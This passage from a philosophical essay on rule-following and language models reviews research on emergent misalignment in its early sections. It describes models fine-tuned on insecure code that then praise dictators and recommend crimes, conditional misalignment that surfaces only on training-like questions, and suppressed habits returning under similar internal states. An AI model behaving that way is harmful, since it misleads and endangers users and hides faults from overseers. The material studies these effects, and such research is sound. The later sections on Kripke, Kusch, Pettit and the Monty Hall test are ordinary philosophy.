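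That last comparison is slightly unequal, because a model that skipped the first stage had never learned to speak Spanish as Bob either. The effect was also inconsistent. In another version, which linked Alice with capitals, "You are Alice" worked worse than a plain instruction about capitals.

### Insecure code for a security course

Tan and colleagues apply the same explanation to emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues found in 2025. Betley's team fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rate of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

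Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, but Tan and colleagues found that these models still wrote insecure code about as often as the others.

A single system prompt can have a similar effect. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the insecure code during training almost eliminated the broad misalignment, as did a prompt describing a model whose code "often has a subtle error of some sort". A placebo prompt with very similar wording, which mentioned only that users often ask for code, did not prevent it. The prompt's description of the code therefore mattered, not just the presence of an extra sentence.

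The teaching context can limit where misaligned behaviour appears without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested models trained on the teaching requests. GPT-4.1 behaved well on ordinary questions but gave some misaligned answers when the questions resembled the training requests. GPT-4o hardly ever gave misaligned answers to such questions.

### What the model already contained

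Nadaf contrasts two explanations of why training on flawed code would affect a model's opinions about dictators. In the first, the model already has an internal representation of what kind of author is writing, and training on bad examples changes that representation, which affects every topic. In the second, some of the changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect unrelated behaviour as well.

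To test the first explanation, Nadaf looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. The differences between its internal states in the two cases gave a small set of directions, which are patterns of activity that can be stronger or weaker. The directions from four unrelated subjects, including code, overlapped about 657 times as much as random directions would.

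Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful examples while removing these directions from its internal activity at every step. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the original directions to the model without any harmful fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

This is strong evidence that the bad behaviour spreads through something already in the model, but it is less clear what. Without the directions, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad habit, so the intervention may have removed its ability to represent a bad character at all. The teaching context also did not have its usual effect in this model. Training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% when the same code came with teaching requests. Nadaf detected the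 expected difference only in the first training step, where insecure code without the teaching requests pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extends part of the finding to four open models. Strengthening a single internal feature in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

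Nadaf's model had already been fine-tuned into a helpful assistant, so the directions might have come from that stage rather than from pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions corresponding to traits such as evil, flattery and rudeness in copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in its pretraining. They found such directions after only 0.22% of pretraining, and adding those early directions to the finished assistant still changed its behaviour. The directions continued to shift during pretraining, and humour had barely emerged by the end. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not test whether these directions carry emergent misalignment.

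Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested more directly whether changing a model's pretraining changes how it generalises from the same fine-tuning examples. They used a small model and an artificial language in which each task had two coherent answers. In one task, the model could pick out either the last step of a sequence or the first. They pretrained the model on a mixture of both kinds of answer, trained it to prefer one kind everywhere, then fine-tuned it on the other kind in a single setting.

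On the hardest task, the second kind of answer spread to about 7% of cases in other settings when it made up 32.5% of the pretraining examples, and to about 15% when it made up all of them. On the easiest task, it spread to between 15% and 18% of cases whatever its share. So pretraining can affect how far a lesson spreads, but here it mattered mainly for a task the model had learned poorly.

Changing the pretraining of an ordinary language model has had less effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models that had seen different kinds of text about AI, including one with extra examples of AI behaving well. All of them became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning, so the extra examples were not enough to prevent the spread. Pretraining could still be its source, because the models also learned from a great deal of text about malicious people.

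### Rival explanations and weaker effects

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal states before fine-tuning to measure how close each test question was to the harmful training examples. Closer questions got more harmful answers after fine-tuning, and the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Models that were simply told to be evil did not consistently show this pattern, and the paper rejects the idea that the fine-tuned model acquires a general evil persona.

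They also changed the format of the training examples while keeping the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into short computer programs. These changes reduced the misalignment by 52.5% on average. They found no single direction that worked for every fine-tuned model. In one case, removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code increased the misaligned answers of a model trained on bad medical advice from 4.5% to 15.3%.

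These results are evidence against a single switch from good to evil, but they fit the broader idea that earlier learning affects how a model generalises from new examples. Li, Dai and colleagues measure closeness by the model's internal states before the harmful training, so their explanation also depends on what the model had already learned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise used a model's states before fine-tuning to predict its later scores on individual questions. The states accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation, and the patterns differed with the training data.

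Many models show little or no effect. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found almost no change in Qwen3.8-27B. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to minor properties of the data. A misaligned model seemed to recover after a few good examples, largely because the good answers differed in length from the bad ones.

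So pretraining on human text does not give every model the same tendency to generalise from insecure code to bad behaviour elsewhere. The Spanish experiments are better evidence that earlier learning can determine which of two lessons a model learns, because the researchers reversed the outcome by changing one sentence.

### Taking an example in one way rather than another

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* gives a simple example of the underlying problem. Someone points to two nuts and says, "This is called 'two'." The learner might think "two" is the name of that particular group of nuts. A further explanation could correct him, but he might misunderstand that too.

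In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the instruction serves as the further explanation, leading the model to treat Spanish as something it does on request and capitals as something it does generally. But an explanation also needs interpreting, as "carry" does in Kripke's puzzle, and *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) traces this point to Wittgenstein. In the experiment with Alice and Bob, for example, "You are Alice" affected what the model learned from German answers only because earlier training had linked Alice with German. "You always speak in Spanish" also relied on earlier training, though less obviously, because the model had already learned to respond to those words.

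The model may still learn something different from what the instruction means. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers from a copy of the model that they had told to love owls. The fine-tuned model then named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. During training, adding an instruction to love owls prevented the increase, as did one to hate owls, but one to love birds did not. The word "owl" apparently mattered more than the attitude. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found something similar when researchers taught a model a made-up word and then used that word in training instructions. Prompts that negated the instruction often still brought back the bad behaviour.

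This makes it harder to say when a model is in the same situation as before. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a suppressed habit returned most strongly after prompts that put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. This similarity predicted the habit's return better than similarity in the prompts' wording or meaning. Wittgenstein's pupil thought he was going on in the same way when he wrote 1004 after 1000. A model's internal states may likewise be similar for prompts that people would consider different, although the evidence so far is only correlational.

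### Does community practice enter through the text?

Wittgenstein responded to the endless series of interpretations by pointing to training and custom. Morelli (2024), in *Wittgenstein on Habit and Custom*, lists four sections of the *Investigations* that use his main word for custom, *Gepflogenheit*, three of them in the discussion of rules. In one, Wittgenstein says that a person follows a signpost only insofar as there is a regular use of signposts.

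Pretraining exposes a model to patterns in what people say and do. People who announce that they are speaking Spanish usually continue in Spanish. A lecturer who asks for flawed code for a class usually wants something different from a person who slips it into a customer's website. A model that predicts human text well has to reflect some of these patterns, and they can affect how it generalises from a few thousand fine-tuning examples. Through training, community practice is therefore one of the causes of what the model does.

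But training can have the same kind of influence without a community. Nobody had a custom of speaking German when called Alice before the researchers created the examples, yet training on them gave "You are Alice" much the same effect as an ordinary instruction. The text also contains what people condemn as well as what they approve. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a direction for evil, among others, early in pretraining. A model can learn how villains write without learning which of their actions are wrong. Whether learning from text could ever replace taking part in a practice is a separate dispute.

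The cause of a generalisation also doesn't provide a standard for judging it. Suppose an engineer asks two of the fine-tuned models for the common word for H2O. The model trained without an instruction replies "AGUA", and the one trained with the Spanish instruction replies "WATER". Their training explains both replies, but if it were also the standard for judging them, neither could be a mistake, which is Kripke's objection from errors again. An engineer who wanted only capitals would count "AGUA" as a mistake, while one who wanted both capitals and Spanish would count "WATER" as the mistake.

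Emergent misalignment shows the difference clearly. If pretraining determined the *correct* lesson of the insecure code, a model that went on to praise dictators would have learned correctly. Researchers call the result misalignment because they judge it by how an assistant ought to behave, not by what the training produced. In the artificial language that Askin and colleagues used, neither kind of answer was better in itself, and they designated one as aligned and the other as misaligned. Swapping the labels would change which answers counted as misaligned without changing the outputs.

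A follower of Wittgenstein might reply that human rule-following also rests on training. Wittgenstein allows that someone who has run out of reasons for continuing a series as she does can say only that this is what she does. But he does not conclude that whatever training produces is correct. The pupil who writes 1004 has done the teacher's exercises and is still wrong. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that following a rule requires a practice in which people can evaluate, correct and justify what others do, so a machine may match the pattern of addition without following its rule. On that view, pretraining could make a model agree with a community's practice without making the model answerable to it. When the engineer marks "AGUA" as wrong, she applies a standard that she could also apply if a model with random weights had happened to produce the same reply.

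## A pupil among other speakers: the collectivist answer to Kripke

An engineer who marks a model's reply as wrong applies a standard from outside the model. Collectivists think that all standards of correctness, including those for a child's sums, come from people who hold one another to them.

Imagine a seven-year-old, Ruth, who is learning to add. She writes 8 + 5 = 12, her teacher asks her to count again, and she changes it to 13. She writes 19 + 19 = 28, and her brother tells her that she forgot to carry. After a few months she gets most sums right and finds some of her own mistakes. She also tells a younger child that 7 + 6 isn't 14. Her teacher tells Ruth's parents that she can add.

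Kripke's sceptic would say that all of Ruth's answers, including the corrected ones, fit a function like quus as well as they fit addition. Collectivists reply that the sceptic has left out the people around her.

### When others may say that she means addition

Kripke distinguishes two responses to the sceptic. A straight solution identifies a fact that makes Ruth mean addition, as the dispositional answer tries to. The sceptical solution he finds in Wittgenstein concedes that there is no such fact, but denies that anyone needs one to talk about what people mean.

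On the view Kripke calls classical realism, the sentence "Ruth means addition by 'plus'" has its meaning because some fact would make it true. Kripke's Wittgenstein gives up looking for that fact and asks instead when people may properly say the sentence and what use it has in their lives.

The teacher may say that Ruth means addition if her answers agree with other people's in enough cases, especially the simple ones, and her mistakes are not too strange. If she gives 115 for 68 + 57, the teacher can see that she added the columns and forgot to carry, and can still say she means addition. If she gives 5, insists on it, and treats other sums in the same way, the teacher can no longer say so.

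Kripke illustrates how such talk is used with the example of a grocer who receives a slip marked "five red apples" and hands over one apple for each numeral up to five. The customer can deal with him because they count alike. When Ruth is older, a shopkeeper who hears that she can add may let her work the till unsupervised, though nobody has seen her do most of the sums the job will require. If she starts charging a total of 5 pence for two items costing 68 and 57 pence, he will take her off the till and stop saying that she can add.

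On this account, people's agreement about sums is a brute fact, and Kripke does not claim that it makes Ruth mean addition. By contrast, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Horwich thinks that Ruth means by a word whatever it means in her community, and that the community's dispositions determine that meaning. Horwich applies a dispositional answer to a group, so his view faces some objections that Kripke's does not.

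### Robinson Crusoe

Without the other people, only Ruth's own inclinations are left. She feels sure that the answer is 125, but if her confidence is the only test, 5 would have been right had she felt sure of that instead. On that test, she could never be inclined to say 125 when she should say 5. Kripke concludes that the idea of a rule guiding a person has no substantive content when we consider that person in isolation.

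Kripke allows that Ruth still adds when she is alone in her bedroom. He says we can regard even a physically isolated person, such as Defoe's castaway Robinson Crusoe, as following rules. When we do, we are "taking him into our community" and applying to him the tests we apply to one another.

Critics have attacked this remark from opposite sides. Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, compares Crusoe with a tree on his island. We imagine the tree using concepts we learned from other people, but it would be there whatever anyone thought, and Blackburn asks why the same shouldn't be true of Crusoe's rule.

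Kusch (2002), in *Normativity and Community*, objects that Crusoe could not pass our tests for rule-following. We judge whether someone is following a rule mainly by whether she can explain herself when we talk to her. Someone who only watched Crusoe could establish that his behaviour accorded with a rule, but not that he was following it. For example, many tourists on the London Underground stand on the right of the escalators without having understood the signs.

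Kripke can reply to Blackburn that his account concerns only when *we* may say that Crusoe follows a rule. But he then has nothing to say about whether a Crusoe nobody ever hears of follows one, and many people will think this question has an answer.

### Rules as institutions

Kusch thinks Kripke requires too little of a community. Building on a list by Colin McGinn, he sets out a range of views about how a person must be related to a group to follow a rule. The table lists several of these views and what each implies for a castaway who grew up among other people and for someone who has been alone since birth.

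| Held by | To follow a rule, a person must | Adult castaway | Alone since birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Bloor, Kusch | belong now to a group whose other members follow the same rule | Not if he has lost his social ties | No |
| Norman Malcolm, Meredith Williams | have belonged at some time to a group that follows rules | Yes | No |
| Kripke | behave in a way that an existing group judges similar to its own way of following that rule | Yes, if his behaviour is similar | Yes, if his behaviour is similar |
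| Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker | behave in a way that an existing group judges similar to following some rule or other | Yes | Yes |

Kusch defends the view in the first row, which he shares with Bloor, a sociologist of science. They combine it with meaning finitism, the view that past uses of a word never settle its next use. Kusch thinks that a rule gets its content through its applications, so we can't separate laying down a rule from applying it as neatly as people usually suppose. For example, when he and his wife agreed to go running every morning, they had not considered hangovers, early appointments, visiting relatives or the Olympics on television. Each time one of these came up, they had to decide whether the rule still required a run, and in doing so they partly decided what the rule was.

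If Kusch had made the rule for himself alone, any decision of his would have been right, because nothing else would have fixed what the rule required. Once his wife shares the rule, he can decide that a headache excuses him and find that she disagrees. Kusch thinks "correct" gets its meaning from this possibility that others will reject what he allows. The possibility must exist for each particular rule, so his family's habit of correcting one another about Sunday dinners would not give "correct" a meaning for a private rule about running.

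On this view a rule is a social institution like money, which exists because people treat certain things as money. Kusch accepts Margaret Gilbert's analysis of what it takes for a group to have a social rule. The members regularly do what the rule requires, treat failure to do it as a fault, criticise and pressure those who fail, and believe they have a claim on one another to comply. They use words like "ought" and "wrong", and feel bound by the rule themselves. Ruth meets these conditions for addition when she accepts her brother's correction and later corrects the younger child.

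### Is an electric scooter a vehicle?

A park entrance has a sign saying "No vehicles". For decades the wardens have turned away cars and motorbikes and let in prams, children's tricycles and wheelchairs. Then a man rides up on an electric scooter. The warden stops him because the scooter has a motor. The man points out that a woman on a motorised mobility scooter goes through the gate every morning.

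The record fits several rules. A vehicle might be anything with a motor that isn't an aid for disabled people, or anything that needs a licence, or anything heavy enough to injure a child badly. Nobody has had to choose between these before. The town council discusses this and decides that electric scooters are vehicles but mobility scooters are not. A year later, after complaints, it reverses its decision on electric scooters.

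A finitist would say that the council's decision added to what "vehicle" means on that sign, rather than discovering what it had meant all along, and that the later reversal changed the meaning again. This is plausible for the scooter, but finitists also say the same about the next ordinary car. On their view, the warden still has to judge that it is similar enough to the earlier ones, and the only difference is that nobody will disagree with him.

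They also have to say it about 68 + 57, where it is much harder to accept. The council could reasonably have decided either way, but Ruth's teacher couldn't reasonably have decided on 5, because Ruth can work out the sum from smaller sums that everyone already accepts: 60 + 50 = 110, 8 + 7 = 15, and 110 + 15 = 125. A finitist can reply that each step is a further application that people might have made differently, and that the answer seems forced because training leads everyone the same way. That reply is consistent and explains why nobody hesitates, but it doesn't explain why a person who did hesitate would be making a mistake.

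The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related proposal by George Wilson, who thinks that what we mean by an expression is settled only over time. Michael Kremer argues that this view risks becoming subjectivism, where a word means whatever its users later decide.

### The community's own use is finite

Ruth's community has also done only finitely many sums. If we replace 57 in the definition of quus with N, a number larger than any that a person or machine has ever added, then everything anyone has done with the plus sign fits the new function. Appealing to what people *would* say doesn't obviously help, since their dispositions are finite too.

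Blackburn concludes that if being finite prevents one person from meaning addition, it prevents everyone. He describes a "thoroughly Goodmanned" community, a reference to Nelson Goodman, who invented "grue". Its members have each understood the same examples differently. They have agreed so far by luck and will disagree when they reach new cases. A sceptic can ask what makes our own community different.

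Kripke accepts that a community has no more facts to offer than an individual, but he argues that its members may still treat one another as following rules. Blackburn answers that Ruth may likewise treat her earlier and later selves as following one rule, since they are related much as members of a community are. Boghossian also argues, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that we can state conditions for saying what someone means without mentioning anyone else. For example, Ruth might say that she means addition if her answers match those she gave before and hold up when she checks them.

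Collectivists reply that yesterday's Ruth can't argue with today's. Her brother can refuse to accept 28, give a reason she had not thought of, and keep arguing until she gives in. Kusch quotes Michael Esfeld's version of the point, that a person's present disposition always has a privileged position over her past ones because a past self cannot reply. This difference helps explain why other people catch mistakes that we miss. But it doesn't solve the problem of finitude, because Ruth and her brother will also stop arguing after finitely many exchanges, and a quus-like function will fit everything they said.

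A further objection is that the sceptic's argument also applies to the conditions that Kripke puts in place of facts. "Say that Ruth means addition when her answers agree with ours" is itself a rule, and the sceptic can invent a rival, such as "Until 2030, say that Ruth means addition when her answers agree with ours, and after that, say it when she owns a bicycle." Everything teachers have said about their pupils fits both rules. If no fact about meaning makes the ordinary rule the right one, then Kripke has not told the teacher when she may say that Ruth means addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents an argument of this form against any theory that gives such sentences a function other than stating facts. Wright (1984) also doubted whether the sceptical solution was coherent.

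Kripke could answer that he is only describing when people say such things. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren Goldfarb objects that conditions of this kind are then merely descriptive. They specify when teachers say that a pupil can add, but not whether the teachers are right to say it.

Finitude does not trouble Bloor and Kusch in the same way, because they already hold that nothing about past use settles the next case. If anyone ever has to add numbers larger than N, the community will decide what to accept. But they have difficulty explaining how the community could decide wrongly.

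### Could everyone be wrong?

Suppose that tomorrow everyone except Ruth says that 68 + 57 is 5. Blackburn thinks it obvious that this would not make her wrong to say 125. In an orchestra, he says, harmony with the other players can itself be the standard, so a note that clashes with everyone else's chord is wrong. Judgements are different, because if Ruth says that daffodils are yellow, she is talking about daffodils, not about other people's opinions.

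John McDowell raises the same worry about collectivism. Wittgenstein objected that if a person's standard is private, whatever seems right to that person will be right, and so we can't talk about "right" in that case. The same reasoning applies if the community is the standard, because whatever seems right to the community will then be right.

Kusch adopts a reply by Donna Summerfield. A community consists of individuals and is not a large person to whom things seem right or wrong. Each individual can be out of step with the others, and so can make mistakes. This explains how Ruth could be wrong when she wrote 28, but not how anyone could be wrong when everyone agrees, because nobody is then out of step.

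Something close to this has happened. In 1873 William Shanks published pi to 707 decimal places, but he had gone wrong at the 528th. Nobody noticed until D. F. Ferguson recalculated the digits in the 1940s. Anyone who looked up the 528th digit in 1900 would have found the wrong one, and no one would have corrected them. A collectivist can say that Shanks's readers also accepted methods for calculating pi, and that those methods gave a different digit when carried out properly. That seems right, but it relies on what the methods yielded in 1900, before anyone had applied them correctly to that digit. A finitist who denies that past use settles new cases can't appeal to this, and can say only that later people counted the digit as a mistake.

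The imagined agreement on 5 could also come about in different ways. If people still got 125 by counting out 68 marbles and 57 marbles together, their practices would conflict, and they would have reason to think they had made a mistake. If they changed everything that depends on addition to fit, including how they count, it would be more natural to say that "plus" had come to mean something else. Their agreement might then make 5 the correct answer to "68 plus 57" by changing which function "plus" stands for, but the sum of 68 and 57 would still be 125.

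### Agreement as a condition of the practice

That distinction suggests a more modest role for agreement. Wittgenstein compares it to measurement. If people usually got wildly different results when they measured the same table, there would be no practice of measuring. It doesn't follow that the table's length is whatever most people say it is. Similarly, nobody could teach or use addition if people's answers rarely agreed, but their agreement isn't what makes 125 the correct answer.

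McDowell gives the community a role of this kind. He thinks the endless series of interpretations starts only if we mistakenly assume that understanding a sign always means interpreting it. Ruth's teachers have initiated her into a custom, and she acts within it when she writes 125, without first interpreting the plus sign. McDowell sees nothing wrong with calling it a fact that she means addition, provided we don't demand an account of that fact that leaves out meaning.

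A sceptic may feel that McDowell has refused to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can ask what makes standards of correctness possible without assuming that understanding is interpretation. Verheggen thinks this question has an informative answer even if no one can reduce meaning to something else. On her view, a person has a language only if that person has used words to communicate with someone else about a shared world, because this is how speakers become aware that they might be mistaken. On this view, Ruth would not have to mean by her words what her community means by them.

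Baker and Hacker agree with McDowell that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding, and think that Kripke's sceptic offers an absurdity rather than a problem. But they see no need for a community, because they think a practice requires many *occasions* of acting in a regular way, and that one person can supply them all.

### A person alone from birth

McGinn also takes this view. He asks us to imagine God creating a single person who has concepts and follows rules, and wonders how creating neighbours could make such a difference to her. He also asks whether you could still follow rules when you woke up if everyone else had died while you slept. Kusch answers that these examples assume what is in dispute. Someone who thinks rule-following is a relation to other people will deny that God could create a rule-follower on her own, just as he couldn't create a sister without a sibling.

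McGinn also argues that the inventor of any rule must have followed it before anyone else did. Kusch replies that whoever invented rugby could not have followed its rules alone. This example refutes the general claim but leaves open whether someone could invent and follow a simpler rule alone.

Baker and Hacker describe such a case, in which Crusoe decorates his walls with a repeated pattern of dots and dashes. One day he finds four dots in a row where the pattern has three, looks annoyed, rubs one out, and checks the marks nearby against his original. He seems to be correcting a mistake. Williams objects that we see it this way because we know how we would continue the pattern. Perhaps the fourth dot was a permitted variation, and Crusoe rubbed it out because he was tired of the old pattern and wanted a new one.

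She is right that his behaviour allows both descriptions. But so does Ruth's when she changes 12 to 13, and a sceptic could also give a deviant description of her teacher's behaviour. If this ambiguity shows that Crusoe has no rule, it also threatens the claim that the community has one.

In another example, which Blackburn credits to Michael Dummett, a Crusoe who has been alone since birth finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it, using diagrams he has drawn. Kusch quotes Norman Lillegard, who finds it ludicrous to suppose that such a person would think of one arrangement as the *solution*. Kusch compares the diagrams to the scent trails that lead ants back to food. The trails guide the ants, but we don't suppose that ants have ideas of correct and incorrect.

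Blackburn's best argument is that if a solitary person such as Crusoe classifies things in order to predict what will happen, some of his predictions will fail, so he can't sensibly think that whatever seems right to him is right. Kusch considers a similar example from Grant Gillett, in which a solitary boy keeps dried fruit in pots he has dyed red. The boy's colour vision changes, he thinks the fruit has run out, and he later discovers that it hasn't. Kusch replies that having an expectation disappointed is not the same as having an idea of correctness, and that a boy who could work out that his eyes had misled him would already have that idea.

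Both have a point. The boy can tell from a failed prediction that something is wrong, but not whether he misapplied his word for red, changed its meaning, or had a false belief about the fruit. But Kusch has not shown that only other people could teach him to tell these apart.

### Pettit and Ginsborg

In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit (2023) gives other people an essential role without making their agreement the standard for following a rule correctly. He imagines creatures like us who do not yet follow rules and asks how they might start to.

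They begin with an ability that many animals have. A pigeon can learn from a few examples to peck at triangular doors for food, and will then peck at triangular doors of other colours. It responds to triangles, but Pettit denies that it follows a rule, because it can't think about triangularity itself and try to respond to it correctly.

The next stage comes from acting together. When two of the creatures go out to gather a certain kind of plant, each must have that kind in mind and expect the other to as well. Pettit draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who reports that children between one and three already build towers and roll balls back and forth together, and protest if a partner stops playing properly. The creatures can now think about and name kinds of plant and kinds of game.

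Finally, they teach and learn from one another. When two of them disagree about whether a plant is of the right kind, they assume that at least one of them is not working properly. This assumption distinguishes Pettit's view from the view that the majority's answer is correct by definition. If Ruth and her brother give different answers to 19 + 19, they both conclude that someone has made a mistake.

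Pettit also allows that people usually follow rules out of habit. He compares them to a cowboy who lets the cattle choose their own way but is ready to intervene if one strays. Someone may mistake a pepper for a tomato without thinking, but she will look again after the first bite.

Pettit acknowledges Alexander Miller's suggestion that the story may be circular, since it might presuppose rule-following at some stage. For instance, the plants the gatherers have picked so far belong to many kinds, so the sceptic could ask which kind they both have in mind.

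Ginsborg looks for a middle position based on the individual. She thinks Ruth means something by "plus" if Ruth is disposed to use it in certain ways and takes those uses to be *appropriate* to what came before. A child who has counted 2, 4, 6 and goes on to 8 may feel that 8 fits, although she couldn't state any rule. Ginsborg calls this primitive normativity, because the sense of fitting does not depend on already grasping a rule. This sense would distinguish Ruth from someone who merely blurts out numbers when she sees a plus sign. Ginsborg takes this attitude to be part of human nature, rather than something a community creates.

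Ginsborg's critics, including Verheggen and Miller, reply that her account doesn't solve the problem of the next case. Ruth's sense that her answers are appropriate accompanies only the answers she gives or would give, and these fit more than one function. If Ruth felt that 5 was appropriate for 68 + 57, Ginsborg would have to say either that 5 was then correct or that something other than Ruth's attitude made it wrong.

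### What the positions require of a rule-follower

These philosophers were mostly thinking about people, but their conditions apply to anything that might follow a rule. The philosophers disagree about three abilities Ruth acquired: she can be corrected by others, treat a correction as a reason to change what she does, and correct other people.

| Position | Must others be able to correct it? | Must it treat correction as bearing on its own use? | Must it correct others? |
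|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke | Others must be able to compare its answers with theirs | No, if its answers agree well enough | No |
| Bloor and Kusch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker and Hacker, McGinn | No | It must be able to correct itself | No |
| Pettit | Yes | Yes | Yes, when it thinks the others are wrong |
| Ginsborg | No | It must take its own responses to be appropriate | No |

McDowell's condition does not fit neatly into the table, because he asks whether someone's training initiated her into a custom, which a bystander could not tell from her answers alone.

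A change in behaviour alone does not meet the requirement in the middle column. A shopkeeper's till that gives wrong totals will give different ones after it is repaired, but Ruth changes her answer because she accepts that 28 was wrong by a standard she was already trying to meet. If she had checked the sum and found that her brother had made the mistake, she could have refused to change it. Kusch thinks a rule-follower must have the ideas of correct and incorrect herself, and that it is not enough for an observer to apply them to her.

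Kripke's condition is the easiest for a machine to meet, since it requires only answers that agree with ours. It also seems the easiest to test, since an examiner could compare the machine's answers with a list of accepted ones, though Barman and colleagues remark that a benchmark records judgements made at one time, whereas a speaker is accountable to a practice that continues. A test of the word "vehicle" compiled in the year the council banned electric scooters would still count them as vehicles after the council changed its mind, but a warden who kept turning them away would have to justify it to the people at the gate.

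## Physicists, a fringe paper and an altered puzzle: do language models belong to the practice?

Physicists can't read everything written about their subject, and they have no written rule for what to ignore. The sociologist Harry Collins, who has spent 45 years among the physicists who search for gravitational waves, asked some of them how they decide. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) use the physicists' replies to argue that language models learn what a community has written but miss the conversation in which its members work out what to take seriously.

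### Why the physicists did not read on

Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space. The standard detectors send light along two paths in a vacuum and compare the beams. Collins sent a small group of physicists a paper in which a university physics professor argued that such detectors were badly flawed. One of them praised the writing and the clear figures, but they all recognised the paper as fringe work and chose not to study it further.

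In the 2014 study, the physicists gave their reasons. They had never heard of the journal or the author, who had achieved little in science. The same few people seemed to write for the journal and cite one another. The style was wrong, and the paper looked like a typical attack on relativity, long after the field had lost interest in such attacks. Collins added that physicists' training directs their attention to some journals and away from others.

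Collins and Thorne consider almost all of this knowledge tacit. The physicists picked it up by talking to other experts in small groups, and could not have turned it into a complete test. Someone could calculate how often a journal's authors cite one another, for instance, but it would be hard to say what score should rule a paper out. (Their own paper, they admit, cites Collins a great deal.)

Another of their examples shows how a practice can contain knowledge that nobody has written down yet. Early builders of a type of high-voltage laser worked from circuit diagrams and naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, but their lasers didn't work. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the top electrode. This shortened a wire whose length turned out to matter, but a builder could follow the habit without knowing that.

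The laser is a better example than the fringe paper, because much of what the physicists relied on to judge the paper is written down. A model with access to a database could check an author's publications and see who cites them. Collins and Thorne allow that models might stumble on similar criteria from text alone, but object that a filter based on how often an idea appears in writing would also reject every new idea. The physicists knew about this danger, and one mentioned the risk of missing an "unknown Einstein". When the physicist Joe Weber claimed that an older type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed, his colleagues considered the claim.

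But Collins and Thorne did not give the fringe paper to any model. They asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and every model said no. Collins and Thorne attributed this either to a settled written record or to developers correcting the models. In either case, the question is easy for a system that learns from text. Their study did not test how a model would handle a paper at the edge of an active field, so this part of their case rests on what models cannot access rather than on any mistake a model made.

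### A goat after the apocalypse

Their second test concerns the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door B. The contestant should accept, because the chance that the car is behind A is still 1/3, so the chance that it is behind B is 2/3.

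In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors in the Monty Hall puzzle were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could see what was behind them. Later versions answered correctly. Collins and Thorne suggest that people had discussed Fraser's example online by then, or that developers had fixed the answer by hand. Collins next tried solid doors and goats that left droppings on their way in. ChatGPT handled this "perfectly", and Collins and Thorne say it remains a puzzle how it did so. This success is also evidence against their explanation, since it seems unlikely that anyone had published an analysis of the droppings.

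In April 2025 they wrote a new version in which a few survivors of an apocalypse play the Monty Hall game, using three boxes that hold one car and two goats. The contestant chooses box A, the host opens box C to show a goat, and the contestant may switch. The researchers gave the puzzle to 20 models and variants, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 3, DeepSeek R1, and versions of Claude, Mistral and Copilot. The answer from all 20 was to switch to box B. Several answers mentioned the apocalypse, but none addressed whether it might change which prize the contestant wanted.

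The authors also explained the original problem to some people and asked them the same question. Ten gave answers that the authors accepted, and all ten raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have a goat, which gives milk and meat, than a car with no petrol. If so, the contestant should stay with box A, which has a 2/3 chance of containing a goat.

The comparison behind this contrast favours the humans. Fourteen people replied, but the authors excluded two who gave no explanation and two who disputed the original solution. Explaining the standard problem first may also have encouraged people to look for what had changed. The ten whose replies were kept did not always judge the probabilities well. Two thought the remaining boxes were equally likely to hold the goat, and another wanted to switch to box C, which the host had already opened.

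"Switch" may not be a mistake. The survivors agreed to play the Monty Hall game, and in that game people want the car. If the contestant still wants it, the models were right, but their answer didn't fit an expectation that the ten people shared, that nobody would mention an apocalypse unless it mattered. One of the ten ended his answer, "It's about context, innit?" That standard comes from how people normally take a question, not from the mathematics, and it is the sort of thing collectivists have in mind when they say that correctness depends on a practice.

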